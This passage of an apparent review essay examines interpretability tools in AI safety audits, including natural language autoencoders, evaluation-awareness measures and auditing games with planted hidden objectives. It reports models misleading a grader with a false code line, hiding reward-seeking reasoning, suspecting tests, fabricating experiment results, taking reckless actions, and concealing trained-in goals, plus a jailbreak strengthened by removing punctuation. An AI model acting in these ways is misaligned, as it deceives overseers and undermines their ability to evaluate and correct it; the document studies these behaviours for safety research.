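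The remedy is to test a label on texts unlike those that suggested it, including some that fit one of the competing meanings but not another. The addition feature passed such a test when it turned up in academic references and was found to be adding there too. The problem remains unsolved for features in general. Lee and colleagues also point out that steering the same feature can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features can appear to control the same behavior.

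### Whether behavior usually comes first

In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie objects that interpretability mostly explains things people have already found by watching what models do. One example is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new ones right. Researchers saw this happen before they looked inside the network. Another example is induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. According to Segerie, researchers detected the sudden improvement in copying by testing the model's behavior, and interpretability showed only that the heads appeared at the same time. Segerie asks whether there are any counterexamples.

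Much of what Lindsey and colleagues found fits the objection. People already knew that language models could add, decline questions and invent papers. In the Karpathy example, the researchers saw the wrong answer before they explained it. The Othello researchers also knew from the start that their model played legal moves, and they had a guess about how it did so.

But the objection confuses a behavior with the mechanism behind it. Watching the model add did not reveal the two routes, and when asked how it added, the model gave a false answer. Similarly, a list of legal moves doesn't show whether the model that produced them keeps track of the board. Having already seen the behavior therefore doesn't answer an auditor's question about the mechanism.

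There are also two small counterexamples to the objection as Segerie states it. Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feature that was active where they did not expect it, and this led them to discover that the model works out publication years by addition. They had not been looking for this.

The other counterexample comes from a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, wrote one sentence of harmful instructions and then refused to continue. The attribution graph connected the refusal with features that are active at the start of a new sentence. This suggested that the model would refuse later if it had no sentence breaks. The researchers therefore asked it not to use punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. The tool led to a prediction about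 the model's behavior, which the researchers confirmed by observing its output.

A patient tester might have tried removing the punctuation anyway. Two small examples can't refute Segerie's broader claim that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

### What a single case can establish

One well-tested case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts, but not necessarily in others. A single case can also refute a general rule. Wang and Veitch showed, using one behavior in one model, that a successful edit doesn't always reveal where a behavior is located.

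Case reports can't establish how often a tool misleads people, because researchers choose which successes and failures to write up. For example, a finding that a saliency method ignores the model makes a more memorable paper than a finding that a method is slightly unreliable. A count of the successes and failures described here would mostly reflect those choices.

Estimating an error rate requires choosing the prompts or concepts in advance, reporting every result and knowing the right answers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* comes closest of these studies, because it counted all 1,885 groups and compared them with a mechanism described in earlier research, but it had to assume that its model adds the same way as the models in that research. For most behaviors of large models, nobody has worked out a mechanism to compare with.

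## Observations from safety audits before a model's release

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous behavior and publish much of what they find in a document called a system card. Interpretability tools have a practical use in these audits because auditors often see behavior they can't explain and have to decide whether it is a reason to worry. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audits of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the company has kept using them in later audits.

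### How an NLA produces a description

The two halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the model under study. The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt and insert the activation at a placeholder, where the model would normally receive the numbers for a token. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs for the reconstructor to work from.

Training aims to make the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

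L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's version, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to small errors.

To compare NLAs for different models, researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

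FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the error from guessing the average activation every time, so that guess scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of V.

These formulas don't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two halves could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm-up stage that trained both halves on ordinary summaries of text, written by the older model Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked the finished NLAs for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

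Readable descriptions can still be wrong. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain. The warm-up may also have shaped what it writes. For the summaries, Opus 4.5 was prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, so the verbalizer began by imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

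On five tests with known answers, the NLA descriptions became more useful as training went on. This is evidence that they carry real information, although the gain on one test was only from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs with each other than for showing that auditors need one.

### Replies in Russian

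Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which suggested that the word had not caused the switch. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

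They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, each of which ended in a different language. The language of the eventual reply kept appearing long before the model began to answer, while other foreign languages almost never did. Without this comparison, they could not have ruled out that the mentions of Russian were stray details, which NLAs often produce.

The model appeared to be fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the training data was faulty and that someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Such data would have taught the model to look for faint hints of where a user came from and answer in the matching language. The researchers later found training examples like this.

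This is a strong result by the discovery standard because reading training examples doesn't depend on the NLA, and the hypothesis could easily have failed that check. On their own, the descriptions would have been poor grounds for accepting the hypothesis, since they were about the model's representation of the user, not its training data.

It is harder to say how much the NLA contributed. An engineer who heard that a model was answering English prompts in Russian might have suspected bad translations without any tool, and nobody recorded such guesses beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't think of a question that would have led them to the same observation if they had put it to a tool that answers questions about activations. That is a good argument for NLAs over other white-box tools, but it doesn't compare NLAs with an engineer searching the data.

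The cause of the replies is also in some doubt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the faulty data caused them, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the data corroborated their hypothesis. They do not report retraining the model without those examples, which would settle the question.

In another case, the team used the NLA differently, to investigate a suspicion they already had. Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem even though its own working kept producing 24, and the team suspected that it had memorized math problems with incorrect answers.

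### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests of Opus 4.6 turned up behavior that looked dishonest. In one example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. Its instructions said that users could not see the tool's output and told it to report results accurately.

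The model might have decided to conceal the conflict, or it might have worked out the answer in advance and paid little attention to the tool. Concealment would worry an auditor much more.

The NLA's descriptions supported the more innocent explanation, that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that stored answer. Some descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

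They checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the features for 91 had the stronger effect.

The graph comes from a method that does not use the NLA, so it is good evidence that the model calculated the answer early. It is much weaker evidence about intent, because a model that meant to hide the conflict would also need its own answer to report. The main evidence against a plan to deceive is that the earlier descriptions do not mention one, but nobody has measured how often an NLA would mention such a plan if there were one.

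### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model, produced a more troubling example during training. One task prohibited macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code, but the model used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The model's output did not mention a grader or misleading one.

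Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The NLA also supplied a motive, which matters because a careless model and a deceptive one might write the same line. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer no separate test of the motive in that transcript.

They did test similar descriptions in an artificial setting with Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a line indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did.

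The researchers steered the model as they had in the carrot couplet, this time editing the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. This is a better test than swapping "rabbit" for "mouse" because the edit changed only what was rewarded, whereas the earlier edit contained the word the researchers hoped to see.

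However, the setting was fragile. Changing the reward size changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also used a different model, so it supports using NLAs to study this kind of reasoning more than it supports the particular account of the macro.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

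Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Auditors call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they can count how often a model mentions it. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that the group doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

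The problem was therefore well known before anyone applied an NLA to it, but auditors could not see how often a model suspected a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but a description from the NLA called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

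Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this systematically. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, ran the NLA on them, and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description was judged to do so. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them.

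Anthropic applied the NLA to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, some of safety and some of ability. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic puts the share of flagged transcripts at 16% in a safety test that gives the model chances to do damage while coding, such as by deleting important files, and at 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software problems.

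For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as a rough noise floor, though 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 6% on an evaluation could therefore easily be noise, but 26% is hard to explain that way. In real conversations on Anthropic's chat site, the rate was below 1%.

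The benchmark figure may not measure the kind of suspicion that matters for safety. Some descriptions named SWE-bench outright, and a model could recognize a famous benchmark's format without changing its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the hardest part of designing the judge was distinguishing references to a test from descriptions of a task's format.

### Why the measure is directional

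Nobody can directly check what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should make a model more or less suspicious. The measure moved in the expected direction in all three comparisons.

1. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, where the rates were lower.
2. They steered the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they steered toward it and fell when they steered away.
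3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A stiff multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a chatty message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering result is less independent than it looks, because an NLA reads activations and the researchers had just added a "being tested" direction to them. Mentions of testing would probably rise somewhat even if that direction had no effect on the model's later choices. The rewritten prompts are a fairer test because they changed only the text. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, also reports a mixed result from the release audit, in which steering reduced the suspicion that the model voiced but, in at least some cases, had little effect on the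 suspicion it did not voice.

Even if the measure moves in the right direction, its size has no fixed meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rate depends partly on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose suspicion shows up in the descriptions of 1% of a response's tokens. Reading the descriptions of 50 random tokens would catch it about 40% of the time, and reading 100 would catch it about 63% of the time, even though the model's state is the same.

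The blackmail test exposed a more serious weakness. It was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it was the only one with a useful number of cases in which auditors could be nearly sure that suspicion was present. The NLA flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model voiced it in. Sparse sampling explains part of the shortfall, but even for tokens right beside the model's statement of suspicion, the NLA produced descriptions that did not mention it. Because the NLA missed many of these cases, a low rate of flagged transcripts on another evaluation is weak evidence that the model was unsuspecting.

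Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, which is enough for a developer to find which of its tests look least realistic. They acknowledge that simpler methods might work, such as probes or asking the model afterward whether the transcript came from a test. They argue that asking could let the model work out something it had not noticed at the time, and relies on it to answer honestly. These reasons are sensible, but the study doesn't compare the methods.

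### Whether the suspicion changes behavior

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem mainly if it changes how the model behaves. To check whether it does, Anthropic's auditors suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and looked for changes in behavior. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes about Opus 4.6, they report "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially in going along with harmful instructions.

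They offered two readings of this. Opus 4.6 might behave worse in real use than in tests. Or noticing that a request looks staged might be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the suppression removed a skill it would still have in real use. Mowshowitz comments that finding out which is right should not be very difficult.

In Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in the series, the same kind of suppression increased deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models. According to the website allthings.how, Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model before fully resolving it.

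By November 2026 Anthropic was publishing a white-box score for evaluation awareness. An investigating model equipped with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judging model gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects suspicion of a test to a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of transcripts that reached this level:

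| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

An outside summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, *Section 4a*, reports about 29% for that model, but this is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

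cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. If 43% of transcripts contain a choice shaped by suspicion, a reader needs to know whether the model would have chosen worse without it. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test will make the audit look too good, and one that becomes reckless because it thinks nothing is real will make it look too bad.

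*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a black-box experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. In one condition, the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

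peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment. It still estimates the quantity that cheema found missing, and it needed no access to the model's internals. But a model that reads an explicit announcement may not behave like one that has quietly formed a suspicion. To study the second kind, an auditor needs some way to tell when the suspicion is there.

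### Confabulation and cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the NLA's false statements. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out each claim about the text and judged whether it was true. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. Claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once.

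They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Longer training improved the reconstructions, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse.

These results fit the team's practice of reading descriptions for recurring themes and trying to confirm anything important by another method. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, describes consistent mentions across tokens as "solid evidence". That seems too strong, because the same verbalizer describes neighboring tokens from similar activations, so a bias in the verbalizer could repeat the same mistake across those tokens.

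All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Auditors care more about claims that a model is suspicious or is trying to fool a grader, and the study has no error rate for those. The rules for reading the output may carry over to such claims, but nobody has shown that they do. The researchers did find generally strong agreement with SAE features, which offers some reassurance, though agreement was hard to measure because NLA claims are often more specific than SAE features.

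Compute limits how much an NLA can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require some 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a longer transcript, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Training also takes a lot of compute, and for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. SAEs and probes need little enough compute that they might be able to monitor a whole training run, which an NLA cannot do.

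Auditors have to choose where to apply an NLA. They will usually apply it to behavior that already looks odd, so it has little chance of finding a problem in a transcript that looks fine.

### Later release audits

Anthropic's later audits follow this pattern. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. These actions could be observed without interpretability tools, but Anthropic also reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that it was breaking the rules.

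By September much of the work was automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude model that uses an NLA to review transcripts, looking for places where the audited model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Anthropic ran this review on transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

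The card lists ten patterns. In one, the model left out a caveat it internally treated as important. In another, it took a consequential step the user had not asked for, while internally representing the user as having approved it. In a third, it reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the NLA's descriptions suggested it had already decided.

The card describes two patterns in more detail. In a simulated conversation spread over many months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well and repeatedly directed the user toward a therapist and other people. Nobody had mentioned a test, but at several points the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise. Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the conversation was a roleplay or a consistency test. This is modest confirmation of the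 NLA's descriptions from outside the tool, though the model could have formed the idea only then.

In the other example, the model wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one of them "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no means of running code in that session, so an auditor could know the claim was false without an NLA. The NLA's descriptions called the passage fabricated and indicated that the model had never run the experiment. They are evidence about whether the model knew the claim was false, which could affect whether a developer trains it to keep better track of what it has done or trains it not to lie.

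Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, and that they matched what it had seen in earlier models. Because the review covered only flagged transcripts, it can't show how common the patterns are. It also relied on Claude models at nearly every stage, from the NLA to the investigator and the grouping of its findings, so a blind spot shared by these models could affect all of those stages.

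### Effects on decisions

The clearest practical result of this work is still the discovery of the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe what Anthropic did about the data, nor do they report that any of their findings delayed or prevented a release. Their plan to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future audits did change later practice, as the scores for the newer models show.

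The most visible change in Anthropic's risk assessment came in the card for Mythos 5.1, where the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and acknowledged that external evaluators had caught them and its internal evaluations had not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" in September. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2, the model with the highest score for evaluation awareness.

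The Mythos 5.1 card also includes a finding that clearly changed what Anthropic did. Some training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Anthropic audited all environments of that type and removed the affected ones from future training. It presents the finding as part of its review of training data, separately from its white-box analyses.

Internal findings can also affect a decision by weakening the other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly on the grounds that the company's alignment assessment found none, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A tool that shows that a model suspects it is being tested, without saying so, gives readers a reason to trust a clean behavioral test less, even if the tool is too unreliable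 to justify trusting the model. This modest use of a tool for justification requires only that the signal be right fairly often.

### Who chooses the cases

All of these cases come from one developer, which decided what to publish. The Mythos 5.1 card introduces its ten patterns as "some interesting behaviors", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present selected case studies. Neither reports how many hypotheses from NLA descriptions the auditors had to abandon, so nobody outside the company can calculate what fraction they kept.

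Outside review only partly solves this. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how well the model could do AI research. METR wrote the summary for the system card, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. This arrangement shows how much say a developer can have even over an outsider's account, although METR disclosed it and the evaluation did not concern interpretability.

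Some of the findings Anthropic chose to publish are unflattering, including the macro case, the rise in evaluation awareness and the false claims its tool makes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their code and trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can count the failures themselves. They can't do the same for the Claude audits, because they would need the models' activations and, for the Russian replies, the training data as well.

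## Controlled experiments with deliberately hidden behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of a released model's problems, so its auditors can't tell how many they missed. An auditing game avoids this difficulty by having one group of researchers train a secret into a model, such as a hidden goal, and asking investigators who don't know the secret to find it. If investigators with a tool succeed more often than similar investigators without it, the difference measures how much the tool helps. The success rate also estimates the investigation's sensitivity, at least for secrets of that kind.

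### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind at Anthropic and published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In the game, the model's hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted this objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. One was for chocolate in recipes, and a more harmful one was against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who noticed chocolate in odd recipes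 had found only one symptom, and to win had to find the objective that explained them all.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three received the model's weights and samples of its training data. An article from United Nations University reports that three of the four teams identified the objective.

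The game showed that skilled people can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular tool. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the teams that could look inside the model could also read some of its training data. Anthropic later explained that interpretability tools had helped auditors win by leading them back to the misaligned training data. That is a success by the discovery standard, because the tools led auditors to the proof, which came from the documents.

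The experiment was also hard to repeat. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that making the model was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project". Investigators who know what was hidden can't take part again, and there are too few expert auditors to keep recruiting new teams.

### Agents that can play again

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes using AI agents in place of the human teams to address the shortage of auditors. Agents suit this role because they can start the same investigation many times without remembering the answer.

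A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. In one investigation, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed.

Anthropic considers interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data to be key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents in these experiments could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents, and an auditor who has the documents can search them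 directly.

Agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, which may make their success rates unrepresentative.

Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. In a separate test, it uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviors, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviors tested, the true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%. Still, conversation alone can evidently find many implanted behaviors, and white-box tools need to improve on that.

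### An NLA without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the 52 invented biases to test whether an NLA could help an agent find the hidden objective without access to the training data. They trained the NLA, and an SAE for comparison, on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it did not know about the original game. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented flaw in reward models. Listing the model's odd habits was not enough.

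Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with NLAs won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but did not reveal the idea of reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate in any version of the test.

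This is a substantial improvement by the discovery standard. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one correct report about 92% of the time. However, an auditor would have to pick the correct report out of mostly wrong ones, which the researchers could do because they knew the answer.

The same result gives little support to the justification standard. If an auditor again starts by assuming a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a method that catches 15% of such flaws finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 17.5%.

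The NLA also had advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models, so choosing the wrong layer would have hidden the answer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was sensible because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it probably favored the NLA.

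Agents could often do well with plain text search alone. The invented documents were in the pretraining text, and agents that could search only that text often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. NLAs did not help these agents. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. NLAs raised these agents' success rate.

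An NLA would be more valuable to a developer when searching its own training data is unlikely to reveal the source of a flaw. Anthropic says that misaligned data might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. This game tested neither case, since the objective came from documents that a simple search could find.

### AuditBench and its 56 models

Results from a single model may not apply to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were easy to notice, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular settings.

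The researchers made four models for each behavior. They implanted the behavior by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it, then trained the models not to admit to it. The weaker version of this second training used only examples of replies that concealed the behavior, while the stronger version also penalized replies that revealed it.

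An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools and the same token budget. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. This scoring suits the discovery standard, but it does not show that an auditor could rely on any single guess.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, reached 58.0%. It used another model to write many different passages, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the target write a user's message, and the other supplied the opening words of the target's reply.

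White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker training against admitting it. On these models, five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. But the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. The table shows how the results varied with training.

| Source of the behavior | Training against admissions | Average white-box result compared with chat alone | Plain-text continuation tool |
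|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | No more than 2.1 points above chat alone |

The black-box tool's lead depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Models that learned a secret from documents tend to reproduce it when asked to continue a document. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

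The white-box tools also varied in how much they helped. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, were among the most helpful. SAEs provided little benefit on average. Steering models toward honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

SAEs did produce some useful leads. One model was skeptical of specific laws to regulate AI, and the agent with chat alone discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, the agent saw active features for AI governance and regulation, asked the model about policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. This is a good example of discovery, but on the same model the agent succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

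In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can provide relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right hypothesis.

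This gap makes it hard to give a tool a fixed score for discovery. Hoffman and colleagues argued that explanation depends on what people do with a system's output, and it seems to depend on what agents do with it too. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool presents its evidence to matter less as agents improve. Their ranking therefore applies to these tools as used by a particular small model, and a stronger investigator might get more from an SAE.

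### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

A white-box tool can seem to have uncovered a secret that simply questioning the model would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and studies it by controlling whether models give true explanations of their decisions.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule could depend on facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. A third of the models learned to give their real reasons, a third learned to give confident false reasons based on facts the rule did not use, and the rest received no training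 in explaining themselves.

An agent saw ten cases with the model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one tool, and inferred a rule from them. Another language model then applied the rule to 90 new cases. The score was the share of those new cases in which the rule predicted the original model's decision.

When the models gave true reasons, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave false reasons or none, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradients measure how strongly small changes to each part of the input would affect the decision. SAEs and attribution graphs did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that most other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input, while gradients reflected which facts affected the decision.

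They also prove a limit on how much a tool's output can improve predictions:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in parentheses. D is the set of cases and decisions already seen, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. The term I measures how much information W adds to D and V about the model's decision, Y, in a new case, X. If W adds nothing, it cannot improve the best possible accuracy. To improve it by 5 percentage points, W must add at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

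This limit applies to an ideal predictor who draws every possible conclusion from D and V. Real investigators overlook things, so a tool could help them by making existing evidence easier to notice, even if it added no new information. That would count in the tool's favor by the discovery standard, but not by the justification standard, which requires the tool's output to be an additional reason to accept a claim.

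Every answer in the benchmark is a rule about ten named facts, so there is little chance of discovering anything unexpected. The benchmark mainly tests whether a tool helps an agent choose among hypotheses of a familiar kind. The results modestly support using gradients to decide what to test when a model's explanations are missing or untrustworthy. An automated search of 78 experiments over about 25 hours improved only modestly on gradients.

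### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies odd model behavior that was not deliberately planted. Nobody knows the true cause of this behavior, so the paper judges explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do after its prompt changes.

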